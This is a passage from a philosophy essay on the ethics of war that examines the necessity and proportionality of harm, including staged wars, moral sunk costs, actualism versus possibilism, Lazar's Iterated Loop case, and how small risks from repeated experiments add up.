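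McMahan thinks the ten soldiers should not count among the people the mission saves, because only 100 people were in danger to begin with. Including the soldiers would bring the total to 110 people saved and 22 bystanders killed, which is within the limit of one killed for every five saved. But the soldiers would be killing 22 bystanders in the course of saving 100 people, which exceeds that limit. They should therefore not go in unless they are willing to let ten of their own number die.

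The rescue is acceptable if ten rescuers die and unacceptable if they live, because people may risk their own lives for others. In *Proportionality and Time*, McMahan says that soldiers' deaths do not make it wrong for them to fight if they fight entirely by choice, but can make it wrong for a government to order them to fight. If so, the rescuers may volunteer, but their government probably may not send them. The rescue already kills 20 bystanders, the most that saving 100 people can justify, and the order would also lead to the deaths of ten innocent rescuers.

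Now suppose the soldiers reasonably expect to be in no danger, but well into the mission the enemy ambushes them in a way they could not have foreseen. Ten will die unless they kill two bystanders in defending themselves. McMahan thinks this is permissible. He holds that proportionality depends only on future harms and benefits, so earlier deaths do not count, and the choice is now simply whether to save ten people when doing so kills two.

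The figures fit the notation for comparing options if each bystander's death counts as 5 units and every other death as 1. The planned rescue is [100, 100] and the defense against the ambush is [10, 10], so each only just passes on its own. But if the soldiers foresee the danger, the rescue and the defense together are [110, 100], which fails.

The case concerns proportionality, but it also bears on necessity, because one alternative to the mission is not going in. Before the mission, the soldiers have to compare killing 22 people with killing no one. Once the enemy has ambushed them, that alternative is gone, and the only less harmful option is to let ten of the soldiers die.

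The same miscounting can also make a mission look necessary when a better one is available. Suppose the soldiers can save the 100 with a raid or from long range. The raid would kill 15 bystanders, and protecting ten raiders from a danger they foresee would kill two more, for a total of 17. The long-range method would kill 16 bystanders and put no soldiers in danger. Both are within McMahan's limit. Both also save the same 100 people, so the raid kills one more bystander without saving anyone else. But if we count the raiders among the people saved, the raid seems to save ten more people than the alternative, and so it appears necessary.

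### When an agent may take the rest as given

The ambushed soldiers may take the danger as given because they can no longer undo their decision to go in. A platoon leader is in a similar position because he cannot end the war. Lazar says that someone considering a particular action within a war does not have the option of not fighting at all. That is true of the platoon leader but not of a president who could order a ceasefire the same day she approves a strike. If she could bring the soldiers home safely, she has to compare the strike with that option.

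Someone who could end the war but has no intention of doing so should not be able to take the war as given. In a discussion of what soldiers ought to do, Lazar writes that we should choose from all the available options and not rule some out because we know we are "too immoral to take them". He applies this to our own actions and to those of people we can influence. Lawmakers are in a different position, he adds, because they have to plan for how others are likely to behave.

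Hurka gives an argument for the same conclusion in *Proportionality and Necessity*. He imagines a nation that is considering an immensely destructive war for a trivial cause, and that will otherwise fight an even more destructive war with no just cause at all. He says the worse alternative surely cannot make the first war proportionate. We should therefore not compare a war with an alternative in which the nation does something wrong.

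McMahan gives a starker example in *Proportionate Defense*. A state is considering a humanitarian intervention and will commit genocide if it does not intervene. If we compared the intervention with what the state would otherwise do, the intervention could kill nearly as many people as the genocide and still count as proportionate.

The comparison must therefore be with something other than the state's likely behavior, but philosophers disagree about what. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka compared war with doing nothing, which meant continuing to act as one would have if no just cause had arisen. Mellow argues in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion* (2006) that the baseline must include a moral qualification. Hurka later added two. The first excludes wrongful alternatives. For the second, he imagines two nations considering the same war, one of which would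 otherwise spend the money on helping its poor and the other on tax breaks for its rich. It would be strange if the first nation's generosity made its war harder to justify, so he compares every war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted.

McMahan objects that this can bring in irrelevant benefits. Suppose a state's least beneficial permitted alternative to war is to collect debts from poor countries. Going to war would benefit those countries by distracting their creditor, and on Hurka's view that benefit would help offset the deaths of bystanders. McMahan instead counts only the good and bad effects that the war itself causes, above all the prevention of harms that others would otherwise cause. This approach seems better because it deals with the worse war and the genocide without requiring us to work out what else the state might have done with its time and money.

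These arguments are about proportionality. The same mistake in a necessity test is to leave peace out of the options because the nation will not choose it. Suppose the war for the trivial cause inflicts 50 units of harm and averts 5, while the worse war inflicts 90 and averts none. If those are the only two options, the first war passes because nothing less harmful is available. But peace, which inflicts and averts no harm, was also available. When it is included, the first war fails because it inflicts 50 units of harm to avert 5.

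The first war is still better than the second, and it can be worth saying so. McMahan makes a similar point about soldiers fighting for an unjust cause. If they have two equally effective ways to achieve a military aim, they ought to use the one that does less harm to bystanders, even though using either would be wrong. This follows from the requirement not to cause gratuitous harm. He does not extend this point to cases where the more harmful method is more likely to succeed, because a better chance of achieving an unjust aim cannot make up for harm to innocent people. So a test that takes a wrongful program as given can identify the less bad way to carry it out, but it cannot justify what the soldiers do.

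Predictions about one's own conduct do matter when they count against a program. Suppose the rescuers foresee the attack and go in anyway, promising to hold their fire. By McMahan's reasoning about the ambush, once they are under attack it would seem proportionate to kill two bystanders to save ten soldiers, however the soldiers came to be there. That promise will be hard to keep. If the rescuers expect to break it, they cannot defend the mission by saying they could have kept it, and they must plan on 22 deaths. Their likely failure to hold their fire is therefore a reason not to go in, even though a nation's intention to fight a worse war does not excuse fighting a bad one.

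### A test for claimed benefits

A benefit counts in favor of a program only if the need for it would have arisen without the program, and from a natural cause or someone other than those who undertook the program. Without the second condition, a nation could take credit for sparing the world a worse war that it would itself have waged.

| Claimed benefit | Would the need exist without the program? | Would it come from someone or something else? | Does it count toward the program? |
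|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the 100 civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saving the ten rescuers | No | – | No |
| Fulfilling soldiers' oaths | No | – | No |
| Avoiding the nation's own worse war | Yes | No | No |
| Deterring other aggressors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deterrence passes the test because the danger it addresses comes from other states and exists whether or not this state fights. Hurka observes that giving in to aggression may even increase the danger by setting a precedent. He does not think deterrence can justify a war by itself, but he counts it as a benefit once there is another just cause.

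Invasions that would be bloodless if nobody resisted are harder to judge. The philosopher David Rodin, whose argument Lazar describes, used them to argue against the idea that citizens' rights to security justify national defense. If the invaders will kill only people who resist, citizens' lives are at risk only because their state fights back. By the test above, saving those lives does not count in favor of fighting. Yet most people think a country may resist annexation.

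Hurka replies in *Proportionality and Necessity* that by threatening to kill anyone who resists, the invaders put the citizens' right to life at stake and so increase the force the citizens may use. McMahan's rescue case is a reason to doubt this, because the enemy would also be wrongfully killing the ten rescuers, yet McMahan does not count their lives in favor of the mission. Perhaps the threat makes the invaders liable to greater harm, so that harm to them counts for less. That would help to justify killing invaders but not bystanders.

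Other reasons to resist do pass the test. The invaders would take away the citizens' self-government whether or not anyone fought, and Hurka thinks that the combined political rights of millions of people may justify a war. Lazar also notes that no one can be sure in advance that an invasion will be bloodless.

The second question can be difficult when a rival might do the same thing. Suppose a state wants to occupy an island, knowing that any occupation will provoke attacks on a minority there. It cannot normally count protecting the minority as a benefit, since its own arrival would create the danger. But if a rival were certain to occupy the island otherwise, the minority would be in danger anyway, and protecting it would count. If the chance of the rival doing so were 30 percent, the state could reasonably count 30 percent of the benefit.

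The rival may be reasoning in the same way, as competing AI developers may be. Each state might be right about what the other will do, and both might send fleets to an island that neither would have occupied if it hadn't expected the other to go. So a state that sees its rival preparing to go also has to ask whether the rival would be preparing if the state had made no preparations itself. If not, the state helped create the danger from its rival, and it cannot count protecting the minority from that danger as a reason to go.

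## Decisions taken in stages

Starting a program can remove the alternatives to it. Suppose a government can avert 100 units of harm by negotiating and making concessions that inflict 5. It could avert the same harm by fighting a war in three stages, each inflicting 10. The war achieves nothing unless the army completes all three stages, and the enemy will refuse to negotiate once the fighting begins.

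Suppose negotiation would inflict 5 units of harm and avert 100, while war would inflict 30 and avert the same 100. The war fails the necessity test because it would inflict 25 more units of harm than negotiation without averting any more. Now suppose the government attacks anyway and reviews its decision before each stage, counting only the harm and benefit still to come.

| Time of review | Options | Verdict on fighting |
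|---|---|---|
| Before stage one | Negotiate [5, 100], fight [30, 100], do nothing [0, 0] | Fails against negotiating |
| Before stage two | Fight on [20, 100], stop [0, 0] | Passes |
| Before stage three | Fight on [10, 100], stop [0, 0] | Passes |

Both later verdicts are correct. A general who takes command before the second stage cannot negotiate, and if he stops, the enemy will do 100 units of harm. The case for fighting gets stronger as the war goes on, because the army has less harm left to inflict and the whole benefit is still to come. Yet the three stages together make up a war that nobody should have fought.

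Only a review before the first stage can catch the mistake, and only if it also covers the later stages. A reviewer who assumes the second and third stages will go ahead, and asks whether to skip the first, will find the first stage necessary too, because the others would achieve nothing without it. Negotiation is an alternative to the whole war, so the reviewer can consider it only if the later stages are also open to change.

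Negotiation can be worth trying first even if it might fail, because a government can still fight after failed talks but cannot go back to talking once it has fought. If the talks have a 40 percent chance of success, trying them first reduces expected harm by 10 units, which is 40 percent of the 25 that a settlement would spare. Fighting at once then passes the necessity test only if the delay would let the enemy do at least 10 units of harm.

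### Continuing a war that should not have begun

*Ending Wars* (Moellendorf 2015) describes a war of this kind. Terrorists have killed several thousand civilians in a powerful democracy and are planning more attacks from a country whose government shelters them. The democracy invades without trying hard enough to find a diplomatic solution, so its war fails the necessity condition. Once the war has begun, diplomacy is no longer possible, and a victory for the other side would give the terrorists a secure base. Moellendorf thinks it is reasonable to conclude that the democracy may continue fighting.

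He infers that whether it is just to continue a war does not depend on whether it was just to start it. Both require necessity, proportionality, a just cause and a likelihood of success, but whether a war meets these conditions can change once the fighting starts. Continuing a war may therefore become wrong even if starting it was just, or right even if starting it was unjust.

Moellendorf first argued for this in *Jus ex Bello* (2008), where he treated last resort as a special case. If a state went to war without first trying the alternatives, it can never meet that requirement later. For wars already under way, he replaced last resort with a duty to pursue diplomatic remedies. The state may fight on only if no such remedy is available, and it must try to create one.

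This duty matters in the three-stage example. Suppose that after the first stage a mediator offers a truce that would avert 95 of the 100 units and inflict nothing more. Fighting on would inflict 20 units to avert another 5, so it would fail the test. An alternative that has lapsed can therefore return in a worse form and still make fighting on unnecessary. If the truce would avert only 60 units, fighting on would inflict 20 to avert another 40, and it would pass.

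Lazar objects that there is no principled difference between asking whether to take up arms and asking whether to lay them down, since both questions are about whether fighting is justified. Moellendorf replies that the two questions can still have different answers for the same war. There seems to be little left to dispute, because the same necessity test applies throughout while the available options change. In Moellendorf's example, they change because of what the state itself did.

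David Rodin's more substantial objection is that a war begun unjustly remains wrong even when ending it would be worse. He compares it to wrongfully dangling someone out of a window, repenting, and finding oneself too weak to pull him back in. Letting go would be worse, but Rodin thinks the dangling still wrongs the victim. Moellendorf answers that a passerby who grabbed the victim and was also too weak to pull him in would do nothing wrong by holding on. The repentant dangler is now doing the same thing for the same reason. Moellendorf seems right about holding on, but the dangler is still to blame for putting the man there. Likewise, the government in the example still has to answer for the 25 units of harm that negotiating would have prevented.

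Fabre (2014), in *War Exit*, doubts that a state may always justify fighting on by its lack of alternatives when it eliminated an alternative itself. Suppose a state had a just cause but attacked while diplomacy was still possible, and the enemy now justifiably refuses to trust its leaders. Fabre thinks the state ought to stop if continuing the war would benefit the state itself or the people at whose request it fights, but may continue if those who would benefit had no part in the decision to skip diplomacy. A government could therefore fight on to protect a persecuted minority abroad, but not to protect the citizens who had demanded the war.

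This seems a fair way to distribute the harm from a mistake, but it is hard to apply. Most countries at war contain both people who demanded the war and people who opposed it or were too young to have a view, and Fabre leaves such mixed groups aside for simplicity. It also makes the permissibility of the second stage depend on who would suffer the 100 units if the army stopped, which the figures [20, 100] do not include.

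### A milder plan that the defender would abandon

In the three-stage war, the first stage is worth something only if the government finishes the other two. If it loses its nerve after the first, it will have inflicted 10 units of harm for nothing. Philosophers disagree about how to judge a first step when the agent could follow it with the right second step but won't.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, best known from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). An editor invites him to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He could do this, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate review. Should he accept?

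The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version of the case to Holly Smith in 1978 and describes two answers to it. *Possibilists* hold that he should accept, because they think a person ought to do something if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. *Actualists* hold that he should decline, because they compare what would actually happen after each choice.

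Possibilists first judge the whole series of acts, then judge each act by the series it belongs to. Actualists judge each act by itself and treat what the agent will later do as a fact about the world. An act-level test also treats the agent's future choices this way.

Suppose Defender can protect his neighbor by shooting Attacker now. He could also guard the neighbor's door until the police arrive in the morning, which would mean a scuffle but no serious injury. He is able to stay all night, but he would get bored and go home at midnight, and Attacker would come back.

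| Course | Harm inflicted | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot Attacker | 8 | 12 |
| Guard the door all night | 1 | 12 |
| Guard the door until midnight | 1 | 0 |

For a possibilist, guarding the door all night is one of the options. Shooting inflicts 7 more units of harm than that and averts no more, so it is unnecessary. For an actualist, starting to guard the door would lead to 1 unit of harm inflicted and none averted. Shooting inflicts 7 more units than that but averts 12 more, so it passes the necessity test.

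The actualist verdict is hard to justify to Attacker, who would die because Defender would rather go to bed. In *Moral Obligations* (2016), Timmerman and Cohen look for a view between actualism and possibilism. Elsewhere they object that actualism lets people avoid moral obligations, since it permits Defender to do more the worse his character is. But possibilism can be dangerous to follow. It requires Defender to stand at the door, and if he stays only until midnight, his neighbor has no protection.

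*Securitism* is a compromise that limits an agent's options to what she can make sure of now. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a course securable if the agent can form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. If Defender could keep himself at the door by firmly resolving to stay, or by giving a friend his house keys, guarding the door all night is an option and the shooting is unnecessary. If no resolution or precaution would keep him there, guarding the door all night is not an option, and securitism, like actualism, implies that his lack of willpower makes the killing necessary.

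Timmerman and Cohen instead propose that "ought" has two moral senses, so each side could be right about one of them. This fits the case fairly well, since we can tell Defender that killing Attacker is unnecessary, because he could protect his neighbor without doing so, and also that he should not start guarding the door if he is going to leave. For judging harm, though, the first point is the one that matters to Attacker.

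Possibilism gives a better answer than actualism about Defender, but it cannot be the whole answer either. It would let McMahan's rescuers go in on a promise to hold their fire that they could keep but won't, so actualism gives the better answer about them. As with the nation that would otherwise fight a worse war, expected failings should count against a harmful plan but never in favor of one. A drawback of this rule is that it forbids Defender to shoot even when he is certain to leave his neighbor unprotected.

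A government may treat someone else's expected failure as a fact when deciding whether war is necessary. Suppose it could contain an aggressor with a ten-year blockade but expects its successor to lift the blockade after two years. It may take the successor's choice as given, as Defender could if the police were likely to come late. It still has to consider whether it could make the blockade last, perhaps by a treaty. If the government expects to lose patience itself, however, it is in Defender's position and cannot use its own impatience to justify a war.

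The dispute between actualists and possibilists also affects whether to start a war that may have to end without a victory. Lazar, in *Moral Sunk Costs* (2018), observes that people tend to treat past losses as a reason to keep going. Leaders should therefore ask, before they start a war, whether they would actually stop when they should. If they would not, that can be a reason against starting. Lazar notes that this takes the actualist side, since a possibilist would reply that the leaders could stop.

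### Harm already done

Suppose the first stage of the war had inflicted 90 units of harm instead of the expected 10. The remaining two stages would still inflict 20 and avert 100, but the whole war would inflict 110 to avert 100 ([110, 100]). The 90 units are a *moral sunk cost*, harm that the army cannot undo.

The 90 units of harm already inflicted make no difference to the necessity test, because they count towards the total whether the war continues or stops. Fighting on brings the total to 110 units inflicted and 100 averted, while stopping leaves it at 90 inflicted and none averted. Fighting on therefore inflicts 20 extra units to avert 100. Past harm cannot make continuing unnecessary unless it changes how much the remaining harms and benefits weigh.

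Proportionality is different, because it compares an act with doing no harm. If that means doing no harm from now on, the army weighs 20 units of harm against 100 of good and may continue. If it means never having done any harm in this war, the army weighs 110 against 100 and must stop. The debate about moral sunk costs is mostly about which comparison to make, and so about whether to assess the rest of the war or the whole of it.

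Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, sets out four answers, following a classification by the philosopher Victor Tadros. In his example, a war may kill up to 10,000 innocent people to save 50,000. It has now killed 10,000 and saved nobody. The number it may still kill is

remaining limit = original limit − (deaths so far × x),

where x is the weight of a past death compared with a future one.

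| View | Value of x | Further deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 100% | 0 |
| Discount | Between 0 and 100%, here 80% | 2,000 |
| Prospective | 0 | 10,000 |
| Addition | Below 0, here −20% | 12,000 |

Moellendorf and Fabre hold the *Quota View*, on which past deaths count in full and the original limit covers the whole war. Fabre imagines a defensive war that may cause at most 15,000 deaths. It has caused 10,000 with almost nothing gained, and victory would cause 8,000 more. If the first 10,000 no longer count, she argues, the 3,000 people above the limit lose the protection they had when the war began. The limit would then hardly constrain killing, because leaders could keep resetting it. Moellendorf adds that people criticized the long war in Afghanistan for its cumulative toll. If only future deaths mattered, these critics would be confused about what proportionality means, but he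 thinks they were at most wrong about whether the toll was too high.

The main objection to the Quota View is that it forbids finishing a war even when one more death would achieve the war's whole aim. McMahan was drawn to the Quota View until Tadros argued him out of it. He defends the *Prospective View*, on which past deaths do not count. In his example, a bystander may kill at most two people to save five from a trolley. She pulls a switch, which malfunctions unforeseeably and kills two. She repairs it and can now save the five by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. McMahan thinks she may do so, even though she will have killed three.

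To support this, he imagines that the first bystander runs to help the victims and a second repairs the switch. The second bystander surely does not have to let the five die because of deaths that someone else caused. If she may pull the switch, it seems odd that the first bystander may not do the same thing with the same result. McMahan makes the same argument about a state that withdraws from a war and another state that then takes up its cause.

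Moellendorf is unconvinced. Using slightly different numbers, he says that we can equally well describe the bystander as choosing between killing three people while letting five die and killing four to save five. He concludes that she may not pull the switch again, since the limit in his version is three. But pulling it again would still kill one more person and save five. His verdict follows only if we compare killing four to save five with an outcome in which she never killed anyone, which she can no longer bring about.

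That does not refute him, since proportionality can compare an act with a harmless option that no longer exists. But it does suggest that continuing a war can be the lesser evil even if the war as a whole is disproportionate. Rodin takes this position, as Uzan explains. Once a war has exceeded its limit without achieving its aim, it will be disproportionate whether or not it continues, and Rodin thinks it is better to exceed the limit by a little and succeed than to have killed 10,000 people for nothing.

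The Quota View also needs a rule for when one war ends and another begins. Fabre is sympathetic to the idea that a state with an entirely new just cause is fighting a new war, so the count of deaths restarts at zero. That rule would be reasonable if it were clear which causes were new, but leaders who had reached their limit would have a strong incentive to find a new cause.

On the *Addition View*, earlier deaths add to the value of winning. The view relies on McMahan's idea that victory redeems past sacrifices. McMahan accepts this mainly as a reason for inflicting more harm on soldiers fighting for an unjust cause. He gives redemption little or no weight in justifying harm to innocent people, so his view of harm to them is the Prospective View. Uzan finds this too rigid and would allow a small increase in innocent deaths, such as from 10,000 to 10,100.

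Fabre replies with a dilemma. If redemption is a just cause by itself, soldiers may kill people without averting any threat, which comes close to killing as punishment. If it counts only alongside the original cause, then the original cause already provides all the justification. The second inference is hasty, since a benefit that could not justify a war by itself might still add to the case for one. The stronger objection is that every death would become a reason to accept more deaths, so a war would become easier to justify as its death toll rose.

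Lazar holds the *Discount View*, on which past deaths count, but less than future ones. He thinks the Quota View is too strict and the Prospective View too lenient, and he tests these views on a case that removes the usual uncertainty about a war's prospects.

A war can do less harm than its proportionality limit allows. Moellendorf imagines a war that is half over, in which the army has committed only 20 percent of the permitted killings and has no reason to expect a harder second half. On one view, the army may use the remaining 80 percent. On another, it should kill no more in the second half than in the first, for a total of about 40 percent, because further killing would presumably be unnecessary. Moellendorf rightly favors the stricter view, because the proportionality limit is a maximum and killings below it must still be necessary.

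### Iterated Loop

In Lazar's Iterated Loop case, a trolley is heading for five people. If you pull a lever, the trolley has a probability p of going down a track where it stops without harming anyone. Otherwise it goes around a loop, kills one person there, and heads for the five again. Someone else immediately takes the victim's place on the loop, and you face the same choice with the same odds.

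Lazar assumes that one may cause at most one expected death for every five lives one can expect to save. In the notation used so far, a death on the loop counts as 5 units and the death of each of the five as 1. A single pull then comes to

[5(1 − p), 5p],

because it kills one person with probability 1 − p and saves five with probability p. It passes when 1 − p ≤ p, which means when p is at least one half.

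You could also adopt a policy of pulling the lever until the trolley stops. Let E be the number of deaths you should expect from this policy. With probability 1 − p the first pull kills someone and puts you back where you started, with E more deaths to expect. So

E = (1 − p)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − p)/p.

As long as p is above zero, the trolley is virtually certain to stop eventually, which saves the five. The policy therefore comes to

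[5(1 − p)/p, 5].

Both figures for the whole policy are the figures for a single pull divided by p, so the policy also passes when 1 − p ≤ p. A single pull and the whole policy therefore pass or fail together.

| Chance of stopping | A single pull | Pulling until it stops | Verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | [0.5, 4.5] | [0.56, 5] | Pass |
| 0.5 | [2.5, 2.5] | [5, 5] | Just pass |
| 0.1 | [4.5, 0.5] | [45, 5] | Fail |

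Before the first pull, the Quota View and the Prospective View give the same answer, since nobody has died yet. This also weakens the complaint that the Prospective View puts no limit on killing. Uzan points out that the deaths could go on forever, but long runs of bad luck are very unlikely. If the chance of stopping is one half, the policy has about one chance in 10³⁰ of killing 100 people or more. If the chance of stopping is much lower, the policy fails the test and you should never start.

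Now suppose p is one half, you pull the lever, and the trolley kills someone. The next table shows how the views differ. It assumes that on the Addition View, a successful rescue redeems half of the earlier death, as in one of Uzan's examples, and that on the Discount View, the value of saving the five has fallen from 5 units to 4. Lazar gives no such figure.

| View | Harm counted at the second pull | Benefit counted | Verdict |
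|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 7.5 | 2.5 | Fails |
| Discount | 2.5 | 2 | Fails |
| Prospective | 2.5 | 2.5 | Just passes |
| Addition | 2.5 | 3.75 | Passes |

The Quota and Prospective Views differ only after this bad luck. The Discount View can make a difference earlier, as Lazar notes, because a rescue after several failures is worth less, and that should count from the start. If the value falls to 4 after the first failure and stays there, the policy of pulling until the trolley stops is expected to avert 4.5 units and inflict 5, so it fails, though a single pull still passes.

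Lazar's version of discounting reduces the weight of saving the five but not the weight of the deaths, so it also bears on necessity, although he discusses only proportionality. The first death still cancels out when we compare pulling again with stopping. But with this discount, pulling again inflicts 2.5 extra units to avert 2, so it fails the necessity test too. If redemption counted, it would also affect both tests.

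Lazar argues for the view by supposing that, after the first death, the next person on the loop would lose only a finger. On the Quota View you must let the five die, because you have already used up the limit. Moellendorf has suggested raising the original limit in such cases, since saving five people may be worth one death and a finger. Lazar replies that the trolley could keep coming around after taking that finger, and we would have to raise the limit each time, because it never becomes reasonable to let five people die to spare someone a finger.

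The Prospective View works well in the finger case, but it allows you to keep risking a life at the same odds no matter how many people have already died. Lazar finds this hard to accept, though he concedes that the expected number of deaths is finite. To explain why, he distinguishes two reasons for saving the five. The first is that their lives would be good for them, which remains just as true after any number of failed attempts. The second is that they have a claim to your help as people with equal moral status, and he thinks this claim weakens as others die for their sake.

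By then, he argues, you have shown the five respect by taking a grave moral risk for them, and you have given them a fair chance. Others may already have lost more for the five than the five could ever give up for others or compensate. Only their claim weakens, so there is always some reason to save them, and you may always risk someone's finger to do it.

Lazar also imagines two identical tracks, with five people in danger on each. You have already pulled the first track's lever three times, killing three people, and you can now pull only one of the two levers. He thinks you have more reason to help the five on the second track, who have not yet had a chance of being saved. That seems plausible when the two groups compete for your help, but it does not follow that the five on the first track have a weaker claim when they compete only with the person on the loop.

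As Uzan says, the Discount View is also useless without an estimate of the discount rate. Lazar doubts that the rate is steep but doesn't try to specify it. In the example above, whether you may pull again depends entirely on whether the rescue is still worth 5 units or has fallen to 4.

The views differ less in real wars than in Iterated Loop. Lazar stipulates in that case that you know the odds and that they never change, but generals have to estimate the odds, and each failure is evidence that they overestimated them. Uzan considers a war that has reached its limit of 10,000 deaths and achieved a tenth of its aim. If those losses were only bad luck, victory might take another 9,000 deaths, and the Prospective View would allow the war to continue. If the first tenth is a fair guide to the rest, victory will take another 90,000 deaths, and the war must end on every view, unless past deaths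 raise the limit a great deal.

The same point applies to a lever whose odds you don't know. Suppose it is equally likely to be a good lever, which stops the trolley 90 percent of the time, or a bad one, which stops it 10 percent of the time. Your chance of success on the first pull is 50 percent, so you may pull. If the trolley kills someone, the lever is now 90 percent likely to be the bad one, and your chance of success on the second pull falls to 18 percent. The second pull comes to [4.1, 0.9], so you have to stop even on the Prospective View.

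With this lever, a single pull and the policy of pulling until the trolley stops no longer pass or fail together. The first pull passes, but the policy fails before you begin because it would kill about 4.6 people on average. Half the time you would be using the bad lever, which kills nine people on average before the trolley stops. The right plan is to pull once and give up if the trolley doesn't stop, and this plan is acceptable only if you will actually give up.

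## Small risks that add up

A single pull of the lever with unknown odds was acceptable, but a policy of pulling it until the trolley stopped was not. The difference was easy to see because each pull was so dangerous. It is harder to see in a program of many acts that each carry a tiny risk.

Suppose a laboratory runs experiments that each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing an accident. If the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one accident in n experiments is

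1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For a hundred experiments, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.5 percent. This is slightly less than a hundred times 0.1 percent because more than one accident could happen.

### Independent and shared causes

The formula suits accidents with separate causes, such as a technician's slip on a particular day. Suppose instead that any accident would come from a hidden flaw in the laboratory's method. There is a 10 percent chance that the method is unsafe. An unsafe method causes an accident in 1 percent of experiments, and a safe one never does. Each experiment still carries a risk of 0.1 percent, which is 10 percent of 1 percent, but the chance of at least one accident is now

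0.1 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Number of experiments | Independent causes | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% |

Someone who reviews one experiment at a time sees the same 0.1 percent risk whether accidents have independent causes or a shared one. Over a long program, independent causes make an accident almost certain, while the risk from the shared cause can't exceed 10 percent, the chance that the method is unsafe.

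The average number of accidents is the same in both cases, 0.1 for every hundred experiments, so if each accident does separate damage and the laboratory carries on regardless, the expected harm is also the same. But a program with a shared cause is less likely to have any accidents and more likely to have several. If the first accident would destroy everything worth protecting, only the chance of having any accident matters, and the program with the shared cause is safer.

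### What a safe record shows

Now suppose the laboratory has run a hundred experiments without an accident. If the causes are independent and the risk is known to be 0.1 percent per experiment, the next experiment still carries a 0.1 percent risk, and the next hundred still carry a 9.5 percent risk of at least one accident.

If the cause is shared, the safe record is evidence about the method. A safe method was certain to produce it, and an unsafe one had a 37 percent chance of doing so. The probability that the method is unsafe therefore falls from 10 percent to

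(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9),

or about 3.9 percent. The risk of the next experiment falls to 0.04 percent, and that of the next hundred to 2.5 percent. An accident would be much stronger evidence, because it would prove the method unsafe and raise the risk of the next experiment to 1 percent. The laboratory should then look again at whether to continue. With independent causes and a known risk, an accident gives it no new information about the experiments still to come.

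The laboratory cannot tell from its record which case it is in. A hundred safe experiments had a 90 percent chance if accidents have independent causes and a 94 percent chance if they have a shared one, so the record fits both cases almost equally well. Yet the chance of at least one accident in the next hundred is 9.5 percent with independent causes and 2.5 percent with a shared one. Someone who cites a good record as proof of safety is assuming that accidents would have a shared cause, and needs other evidence for that, such as knowledge of how the method works. The record also becomes much weaker evidence if the laboratory changes the method.

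### When the unit matters

Suppose each experiment has a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm, so it does 1 unit of harm on average. Suppose it also averts 2 units of harm by speeding up the search for a treatment. The harm and benefit are then [1, 2] for one experiment and [100, 200] for a hundred. The harm is half the benefit in both cases, so the one-for-one rule gives the same result. The chance of at least one accident in a hundred experiments is 9.5 percent, which sounds much worse than 0.1 percent, but a hundred experiments also bring a hundred times the benefit.

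The choice between testing the whole program and testing each act does matter when one precaution would protect many acts. Suppose an inspection would reveal whether the method is unsafe, and the laboratory could then switch to a safe method that works equally well. The inspection would delay the treatment, allowing 20 units of harm. Skipping it fails the test for the whole program, because that inflicts 100 extra units of harm to avert 20. But a reviewer who judges one experiment and takes the other 99 as given will count only 1 extra unit against the 20 averted, and so will never find the inspection worthwhile.

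The unit also matters when a harm can happen only once. Suppose the laboratory plans a thousand experiments with the possibly unsafe method, and the virus it might release would do the same damage however many times it escaped. The program has a 10 percent chance of releasing the virus. Canceling one experiment would lower that chance by only about 4 in 100 million, because if the method is unsafe, one of the other 999 will almost certainly release the virus anyway. A tiny benefit is therefore enough for each experiment to pass, even if the whole program is indefensible. The risk is overdetermined, like the damage to the pumping station, which either of the two raids would have wrecked alone.

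Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) deals with harms of this kind. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, since he would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong even though it harms nobody, if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He limits the set to the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes people who had nothing to do with it. In the laboratory, this principle is a reason to consider the run of experiments as a whole, since canceling any one of them would make almost no difference.

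We don't need this principle when each act adds a separate risk, as with independent causes, because an act-level test can give the right answer if it counts each small risk at its full value. Parfit treats ignoring small chances as a separate mistake, and his example is a nuclear engineer who ignores any one-in-a-million chance. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, we should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

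### Limits on acceptable risk

When the limit on acceptable risk is fixed, as with limits that AI developers set for themselves, the choice of unit matters even if harm and benefit grow together. Suppose the limit is 5 percent. Each of the laboratory's experiments is far below it, but a program of a hundred carries a 9.5 percent risk and exceeds it. The laboratory could comply simply by splitting the program into two programs of fifty, each with a 4.9 percent risk. A limit that rose in proportion to the benefit would close this loophole.

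Applying the limit to larger and larger units has the opposite drawback, because almost any activity becomes dangerous if people repeat it often enough. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar considers choices between preventing a tiny risk of death and preventing a great many headaches. If the risk is small enough, it seems right to prevent the headaches. Over enough such choices, some of the deaths will surely happen, yet it still seems permissible to keep choosing this way.

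The philosopher Tom Dougherty uses repeated risks to argue that two common beliefs are inconsistent. One is that we may not give small benefits to many people instead of saving someone's life. The other is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give her a small benefit. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* replies that his argument depends on an ambiguity in the scope of "permissible". "You may take each of these risks" can mean that you may take any one of them or that you may take them all, and the first doesn't imply the second.

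Limits cause particular trouble for *absolutist* theories, which forbid some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, however much good they would do. An absolutist needs a rule for cases where she isn't sure whether the person is innocent. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a rule requiring certainty that the person isn't innocent would forbid almost everything, while one that permits killing whenever the person might not be innocent would forbid almost nothing. A natural compromise is to forbid killing when the chance that the person is innocent is above some threshold.

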